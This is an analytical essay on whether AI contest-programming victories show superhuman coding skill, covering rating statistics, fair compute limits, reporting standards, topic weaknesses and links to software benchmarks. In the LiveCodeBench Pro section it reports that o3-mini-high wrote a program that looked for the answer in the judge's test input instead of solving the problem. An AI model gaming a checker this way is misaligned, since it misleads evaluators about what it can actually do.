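Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov was a milestone, but it didn't show that the best chess player was now a machine. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. That 58% score corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, but with six games the 95% interval runs from roughly 150 points behind Kasparov to 320 ahead. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and in 2002 another world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz.

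The growing margin later settled that. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates the program Stockfish 18 at 3829, plus or minus 5 points, after 6,750 games of a chess variant with altered starting positions. ChessStats' *Carlsen, Magnus* lists Carlsen, the top-ranked human, at 2840. Taken at face value, the gap of nearly 1,000 points means Carlsen would score about one point in 300 games.

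But the two numbers come from different rating pools. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, compiled a rating list for a similar variant from 808,907 games by 562 programs. Humans don't play in these pools, so the pools' zero point has no fixed relation to the human scale. The error of 5 points applies to Stockfish's position among programs, and more games between programs can't make the comparison with Carlsen more precise.

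Handicap games provide a better link. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a program that starts without one of its rooks. In slow games against players with an average rating of 2166, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, with three minutes plus two seconds a move for each side, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. If the two sides had been equal even with the handicap, the program would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning at least 39 of the 48 decisive games. Fifty-nine games are enough because the result is so lopsided, and the program would be even stronger with its rook.

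Programming contests could use handicaps too, such as making the system start two hours late in a five-hour contest or face a team of finalists working together. Each contest would then be more informative, because when one side wins 95% of the time, a result gives only about a fifth as much information about the rating gap as it would at even odds. The size of the handicap needed to bring the odds back towards even also shows how large the lead is.

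In Go, AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol persuaded people who understood the moves, but five games leave a lot of room for luck. By the same calculation as for other winning streaks, Master's 60 wins put the lower bound on its chance of winning at 95%, which corresponds to a lead of more than 500 points over its typical opponent. Only a player far ahead of the field has much chance of winning 60 in a row, so this evidence depended on a large margin as well as many games. Master then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked human, 3–0, but it won the first game by only half a point, so the score of one game can be a poor guide to the difference in strength.

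Poker needed far more data because the cards add so much luck. In an earlier match, the program Claudico lost to professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets). *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) notes that professionals consider this margin huge, yet after 80,000 hands it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The reported significance of that result implies that a single hand typically swings by about 14 big blinds, nearly 100 times the average gain per hand. By the formula above, detecting a lead of that size takes more than 50,000 hands, so the organisers extended the match. They also paired the professionals. Carnegie Mellon University explained beforehand that one player in each pair would receive the cards the computer held against the other, so that neither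 side could win simply by getting better cards.

Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, removes more of the luck. It estimates how much each card helped the AI and subtracts that from the result. It does the same for the AI's own random choices, because the researchers know their probabilities, and it averages over the other hands the AI could have held. The corrections average zero, so poor estimates leave more noise but don't favour either side. In one match the method cut the standard deviation by 85%, so about 44 times fewer hands are enough for the same conclusion.

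Such corrections can reverse the apparent result. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), the program Pluribus ended an experiment against five humans with a loss, but the AIVAT correction showed that it had played better than they did. Repeated runs are only a partial equivalent for programming contests, because they don't correct for the human's luck or for luck in the problem set.

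*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* makes a more limited claim. It rates AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players, which leaves room for about 180 people above it. The final version played 30 games with each of StarCraft II's three races. With the paper's rating formula, 30 games give a standard error of at least 130 points, so the result supports a high percentile much better than an exact rank. The games were anonymous, and the paper acknowledges that they didn't test whether people could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

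A model's long winning record may not last if the organisers choose different kinds of problems. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveling the Playing Field* that OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 won 99.4% of its public games, yet one human team beat it ten times in a row. This would have been practically impossible if its losses had been independent, so the team had presumably found a weakness. Programming contestants can't exploit a rival's weaknesses in this way, but the organisers can, by choosing problems of a kind that models fail.

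### What a report should state

A developer who wants to show that a system is better than the best human should publish at least the following:

- The exact version of the system, including any program that ranks or combines its answers. It should stay frozen until the last contest.
- The contests it will enter and the human it will be compared with, both named in advance. Picking the best-placed human afterwards compares the system with whoever was luckiest that day.
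- The computing power used, in chips and hours, and what it cost.
- The number of programs generated and submitted for each problem, and how the system chose between them.
- The time allowed, and whether the system worked on all the problems at once.
- The number of complete runs, and how the reported result combines them.
- The result of every contest, including any in which the system crashed or did badly.
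- An interval for the lead, along with the method used to calculate it.

A results statement can be short, as in this invented example: "We froze the system on 1 March and entered the next 20 elite rounds in which the highest-rated active competitor took part. We ran it once per round on 64 GPUs, with one submission per problem. Its performance rating averaged 240 points above that competitor's, with a standard deviation of 380 and a 95% interval from 62 to 418. The results of all 20 rounds are attached." A reader could check the interval, since 380/√20 gives a standard error of 85, and judge whether 64 GPUs is reasonable.

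A developer has to fix the number of contests in advance. Suppose the developer instead divides the contests into ten equal batches, checks the results after each batch, and stops as soon as the difference looks significant. If there is no real difference, a standard two-sided test with a 5% error rate will still find one about 19% of the time.

The confidence interval should treat each contest as one observation. Problems from the same round share authors and a time limit, and some are two versions of the same task, so 100 problems from 12 contests are not 100 independent tests. Miller found that accounting for related questions raised the standard error on one reading benchmark from 0.44 to 1.34.

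Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported for typical tests of language models are 40 to 60% too small. A standard error half the correct size makes a developer think that a quarter of the necessary data is enough. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that, after correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

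### Which limits make a contest fair?

A contest's limits on time and submissions can apply to a machine unchanged. But because the rules were written for people, they don't limit how much electricity a contestant uses or how many copies of it can work at once.

Energy is the most obvious thing to equalise. Nvidia used up to 760 GPUs in the IOI. At an assumed 1 kilowatt per GPU, they would consume up to 7,600 kilowatt-hours in ten hours, while a human body uses about 1 kilowatt-hour. On the same energy as a human, Nvidia's system could run one GPU for one hour. Canaan and colleagues point out that even this comparison is hard to make, because only part of a person's energy goes into playing, and it's unclear whether to count the energy spent on learning. AlphaStar, for example, ran on a single consumer GPU during its games, but its developers had trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32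 specialised chips.

Cost is easier to measure and often more useful, because an employer deciding whether to use a system instead of a programmer wants to know what the work will cost. ALE-Agent cost $1,300 for a four-hour contest, or $325 an hour. But a dollar limit loosens as computing gets cheaper, so a system could pass next year without having improved.

A system that uses parallel copies to write 1,800 programs for one problem looks more like a large team than one contestant. If the copies count as teammates, the natural opponent is a group of strong programmers who can split up the problems.

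The argument for equal limits is that without them a machine may win through abilities the contest wasn't meant to test. StarCraft's designers assumed human hands and reaction times, so Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a movable camera. Earlier programs had used tens of thousands of actions a minute, which made some human strategies useless. Similarly, a machine's ability to make a thousand guesses may not impress someone who asks whether it reasons about algorithms better than a person does.

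The argument against equal limits is that speed, memory and the ability to make copies are part of what the machine can do, and that limiting them would hide abilities that matter outside the contest. Canaan and colleagues observe that people praise a human for knowing more or calculating further ahead, then call the same advantage unfair in a machine. They conclude that complete fairness would require a machine that was practically a flesh-and-blood human, but they still consider unequal contests informative. Equal conditions would also have to make up for what humans lack. For example, Kasparov wanted to study Deep Blue's earlier games before the match, as its developers had been able to study his.

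For programming contests, the case for leaving computing power unlimited seems stronger than the case for limiting it, provided that developers disclose how much they used. The time and submission limits define the task, and a machine that ignores them hasn't taken the same contest. Any limit on computing power would be arbitrary and would suit some questions but not others.

Developers could run the same frozen system with several budgets, such as $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 per contest, rather than choose just one. Ratings can differ greatly between settings. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, lost 287 rating points with a shorter limit on its reasoning. If a system beats the best human at $1,000 but finishes 50th at $10, an employer and a researcher could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same results.

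## Does a superhuman contest record mean superhuman coding?

A system could beat the best humans in contests and still be poor at some kinds of contest problem. It could also be good at every kind but mediocre at ordinary programming work. Different tests measure these two gaps, and the evidence is better for one than for the other.

### Which contest problems were models bad at?

The most detailed study of strengths and weaknesses within contests is from June 2025, so its results are now history. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng and colleagues had medallists from programming olympiads label the problems by topic and by the kind of thinking each one mainly requires:

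- Knowledge-heavy problems reward someone who arrives with the right technique. One asks for the fewest bits to change so that one long string of 0s and 1s appears inside another, which is straightforward for anyone who knows how to apply the fast Fourier transform.
- Logic-heavy problems need a careful derivation, such as finding which quantities to track and how to update them, but no single step is surprising.
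- Observation-heavy problems depend on one insight. In a game where two players repaint coloured cells, the solver has to notice that a table of winning positions repeats every 34 entries. After that, the program takes about twenty lines.

The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the problems rated up to 2000 and 53% of those rated from 2000 to 3000, with one attempt per problem and no tools. None of the 20 models solved any problem rated above 3000.

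The model's overall rating already predicts that zero, so it need not reflect a special inability. Someone rated 2116, as o4-mini-high was, has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. A human with the same rating would probably have solved none of these problems either.

Results by topic are more informative than a single rating, which doesn't predict them. o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level (2400) in only three topics: counting problems, dynamic programming (building an answer from the answers to smaller cases) and segment trees (a data structure for answering questions about ranges of a list). Its rating on interactive problems was about 1500. That rating is based on just 21 problems, and I estimate its standard error at roughly 150 points, but the 900-point gap from grandmaster level is too large to be luck.

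Most models fell below 1500 on game theory, greedy and other observation-heavy problems. They also did badly on case work, where a solver must spot and handle every special case. Human ratings varied less from topic to topic.

Reasoning at length before answering raised models' ratings much more on some topics than on others. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was rated nearly 1,400 points higher than its non-reasoning counterpart on counting problems, but its gain on game theory was almost the smallest of any topic. Turning reasoning on slightly lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's game theory rating.

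Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by humans of similar rating. The model's failures included 34 more mistakes in the algorithm's logic and 25 fewer in the code's logic. The model and the humans therefore reached similar ratings with different weaknesses. The comparison doesn't show that o3-mini had worse ideas than those humans overall, because it includes only failed programs.

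A stranger failure came on an interactive problem, where a program had to find a hidden expression by sending queries. o3-mini-high wrote a program that checked whether the input already contained the answer, as it can in a special mode for testing other people's programs. The program printed the answer if it was there and a default guess otherwise.

Extra attempts partly hide these weaknesses. When o4-mini-medium had ten attempts instead of one, game theory, greedy problems and case work were among the five topics where it improved most. A model can guess the missing insight and let the judge reject the wrong guesses. The systems that won contests in 2025 and 2026 often generated many more than ten candidates, so their victories don't show that they would do equally well on every topic with a single attempt.

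### How two different competitors get the same rating

Suppose a contest has only two kinds of problem, knowledge and observation, and every problem is rated 2400. Competitor A performs at 2400 on both kinds. Competitor B performs at 2800 on knowledge problems and 2000 on observation problems. The Elo formula gives these results:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of solving a knowledge problem | 50% | 91% |
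| Chance of solving an observation problem | 50% | 9% |
| Problems solved, 5 of each kind | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rating from that contest | 2400 | 2400 |
| Problems solved, 2 knowledge and 8 observation | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Rating from that contest | 2400 | 2213 |
| Problems solved, 8 knowledge and 2 observation | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Rating from that contest | 2400 | 2587 |

A hundred contests with five problems of each kind would give B a very precise rating of 2400. If the organisers then changed the mix, B's rating would move by nearly 200 points with no change in skill, and the earlier precision wouldn't help predict B's results. Only a list of solved problems by type would show the difference.

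B is also worse than A at tasks that need both skills. If a task has one step for each skill and both must succeed, A completes it 25% of the time and B 8%, assuming the steps are independent.

Models' coding abilities are uneven outside contests too. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models on six kinds of coding task in six programming languages. Rank correlations between pairs of task types ranged from 0.16 to 0.74, where 1 means that both rank the results in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The lowest correlation was between using software libraries correctly and understanding what a piece of code is for. The 54 results, one for each model in each language, amount to fewer than 54 independent observations because each model appears six times.

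### Where contest scores stand in late 2026

Models have improved a lot since June 2025. By May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 2887 on the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, according to the tracking site Codesota. That is close to the 2851 that *OpenDeepThink* measured for a single program from the same model. A competitor rated 2887 has a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so the zero score on hard problems no longer applies to the best models. Gemini 4 and GPT-6 aren't at the top of Codesota's list, presumably because nobody has published a score for them. The listed figures are overall ratings, so they don't show whether models are still weak on observation-heavy problems.

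LiveCodeBench, an older benchmark with a similar name, barely separates the leading models any more. The top seven models scored between 88% and 91% in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026).

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AetherCode*, objected that Codeforces problems cover too little because the short rounds leave hardly any room for problems that need long, complicated programs. They collected 456 problems from school and university contests, including the IOI and the ICPC World Finals, and had people sort them by difficulty for humans. The problem counts below come from the 2025 preprint.

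| Difficulty for humans | Problems | Solved by o4-mini-high, one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 159 | 65.3% |
| Medium | 145 | 32.1% |
| Hard | 132 | 8.0% |
| Extreme (no human solved it in the contest) | 20 | 3.8% |

The model attempted each problem four times, so its 3.8% success rate on the extreme problems represents 3 successes in 80 attempts. It sometimes solved problems that no human in the contest had solved, but it failed more than a third of its attempts at the easy ones.

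o4-mini-high's scores by topic ranged from 38% on basic algorithms to 7% on problems about trees. This is weaker evidence of an uneven profile than the ratings from LiveCodeBench Pro, because the scores don't adjust for difficulty. There were only 24 tree problems, and they may simply have been hard.

The newest model in those results is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. The closest comparison for late 2026 is Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), updated on 19 November, which uses 18 problems from three years of the olympiad. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%. The agents could write and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and, unlike contestants, received no score feedback before submitting their final programs.

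The models may have seen the older problems in training, but the six from 2026 came out too late for that. By the calculation used earlier for winning streaks, solving all six gives 95% confidence that a model fully solves at least 61% of such problems. That's a good result, and the best human in the 2026 contest scored only 83%. But six problems can't test every topic, and AetherCode divides its problems into 144 kinds.

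The same list also shows that a Codeforces rating can be a poor predictor of results in another contest. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which has a reported Codeforces rating of 3471, scored 40% on the IOI problems and placed 36th of 47 models. A person with that rating would probably do far better on problems for school students. The model may be better at some kinds of problems than others, or DeepSeek may have allowed it several programs per problem for its rating, while Vals AI graded only one.

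### What contests leave out

Contest problems are precise tasks with fast automatic checks. The programs are usually short and written from scratch, and nobody has to read or change them afterwards.

Ordinary programming work is usually less clearly specified, less self-contained and harder to test than a contest problem. A request might be only "search is too slow", with no mention of who is affected or how fast it should be. The programmer may have to find the cause in a million lines written by other people, some of whom have left. The fastest fix might make the next ten changes harder. If the team chooses a poor way to store its data, problems may appear two years later that no test could have revealed in time.

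A person's high contest rating may still be evidence of skill at other programming work, because people who are good at one kind of programming often learn others. Employers rely on this connection when they hire a grandmaster, but it might not hold for a model trained on millions of automatically checked problems.

### Do contest scores predict results on software tasks?

SWE-bench Verified is one of the best-known tests of software work. As Epoch AI describes it, a model receives a project's code from before an issue was fixed and a description of the issue, then writes a change to the code. Automatic tests check whether the change fixes the issue without breaking anything else. By Willison's count, 231 of the 500 tasks come from a single project, Django, which limits their variety.

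Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 72.8% of these tasks, the same as GPT-5.2. On AetherCode, it solved 16.3%, the same as the much smaller Qwen3-32B and less than half of o4-mini-high's 35.5%. AetherCode limited each answer to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have hurt some models more than others. Even so, anyone who ranked models by their contest scores would have badly underrated Claude 4.5 Sonnet at software engineering.

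A model with a perfect contest score can still fail often on other programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the IOI problems, but Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) reports that it completed only 28% of 30 Android programming tasks (95% interval 13% to 42%). Its average "completion rate", which measures how close each attempt came to a full solution, was 82%, so most attempts apparently got much of the work right but failed on the rest. Without human results on the same tasks, the 28% doesn't show that the model is worse than a professional.

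Individual cases are easy to pick selectively, so it's better to compare every model that appears in two rankings. Eleven of the models on Vals AI's IOI list also have scores for software tasks on the official site of the programming language Kotlin:

| Model | IOI problems | Kotlin tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9 | 70.0 |
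| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 75.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.8 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.9 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 47.3 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40.3 | 67.7 |

The rank correlation is 0.36. With only 11 models, a 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a strong one. Removing one model, Gemini 4 Argon, raises the correlation to 0.68.

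One could discount that model's result because its agent program may have held it back. The Kotlin ranking runs different models inside different agent programs, and both Gemini models used one called Antigravity CLI. But excluding an awkward result after seeing it makes it easier to find whatever relationship one expected.

I think the sizes of the gaps are more telling. The top six models in the table average 94 on the IOI problems, and the other five average 50. On the Kotlin tasks, the same two groups average 69 and 63. Contest scores seem to be somewhat informative about performance on software tasks, but a large gap in contest scores can correspond to a small gap on software tasks. Also, the two models that scored 100 on the IOI problems are nearly 16 points apart on the Kotlin tasks.

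### When people review the code

A code change that passes its tests isn't necessarily useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied what happens when people also judge the code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of real issues, plus or minus 19 percentage points. But its working code often wasn't ready to use because it lacked documentation or its own tests, broke the project's formatting rules, or was needlessly hard to read. The study covered only 18 tasks from two projects, and a post about it, *METR Research Update*, advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

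The follow-up was larger. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* explains that four developers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects that they help maintain. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

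Reviewers are also inconsistent. To measure this, METR mixed in human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and LeadDev reports that the reviewers approved only 68% of them. The figure of one half already adjusts for this. For example, if reviewers approved 34% of a set of AI changes, that would be half the rate for the human changes. daily.dev's summary of the same title puts the average gap between the test scores and the reviewers' approval rates at 24 percentage points.

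This is one of the few software results with a human baseline, so it is especially relevant to claims of superhuman coding. But the AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and all 296 changes came from three projects, so we don't know how far the result extends to other software. The agents also got no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR doesn't consider the result evidence of a fundamental limit.

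Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that projects write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks had some flaw. A model's score can therefore be too low on some tasks and too high on others.

### Do contest victories signal broad ability?

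Some people take the contest victories as a sign of broad programming ability, partly because of how developers built the winning systems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has stressed that it didn't train its systems specifically for each competition, and its 2025 ICPC entry was a group of general reasoning models. If a general model wins a contest without special preparation, its ability probably extends beyond contests.

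They can also point out that AI writes a growing share of the code at the leading labs, which need that code to work. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), the experienced programmer George Hotz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra often writes a small block of code better than he would. It was the only model he tried that passed every hidden test in a course assignment, and its program was a third as long as the other models'. He also found that Gemini Neon could outperform him at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation in AI, and that a group of Claude models built a faster server than he could in any reasonable time.

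On the other side, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they still expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their first evidence comes from asking frontier agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Most of Hotz's examples have a fast automatic check, such as a hidden test or a measured speed, so Kapoor and colleagues would also expect AI to do well on them. The share of the labs' code that AI writes is hard to interpret because people may still decide what to build, give AI the tasks that suit it and review the results. On the other hand, writing a research paper is very different from maintaining software, and a rejection doesn't show how close the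 paper came to being accepted.

The existence of a gap also doesn't show that it is growing. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models from the past three years on one hard-to-verify research task and found steady improvement. The author warns that rating each result only as useful or useless can hide such progress. METR's study provides some evidence that the gap is growing, since reviewers' approval rates may have improved more slowly than test scores, but this is one of its weaker findings.

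Kapoor and Narayanan's own project produced an example that supports the optimists. 4o4 AI's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* reports that in the project's first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in the App Store for roughly $25. The project's paper argues that benchmarks can underestimate AI as well as overestimate it.

The two positions lead to different predictions. If contest ability is broad, models that win contests should soon write changes that maintainers accept, and the 24-point gap should shrink even without training on maintainers' preferences. Models with similar contest scores should also do about equally well in large, unfamiliar projects. If the gap is instead growing, test scores should keep rising faster than approval rates. The largest gains should come in work that can be checked quickly, such as making kernels faster,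 and the smallest in choosing a design or deciding which feature to build.

Comparing this year's models with last year's can't distinguish between these predictions very well. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so contest scores and software scores would rise together even if neither ability helped the other. A better test would compare models released within a few months of one another, run them all in the same agent program, and have maintainers review their work without knowing which model wrote it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, the test would need about 30 models, nearly three times as many as appear in both the IOI and Kotlin rankings.
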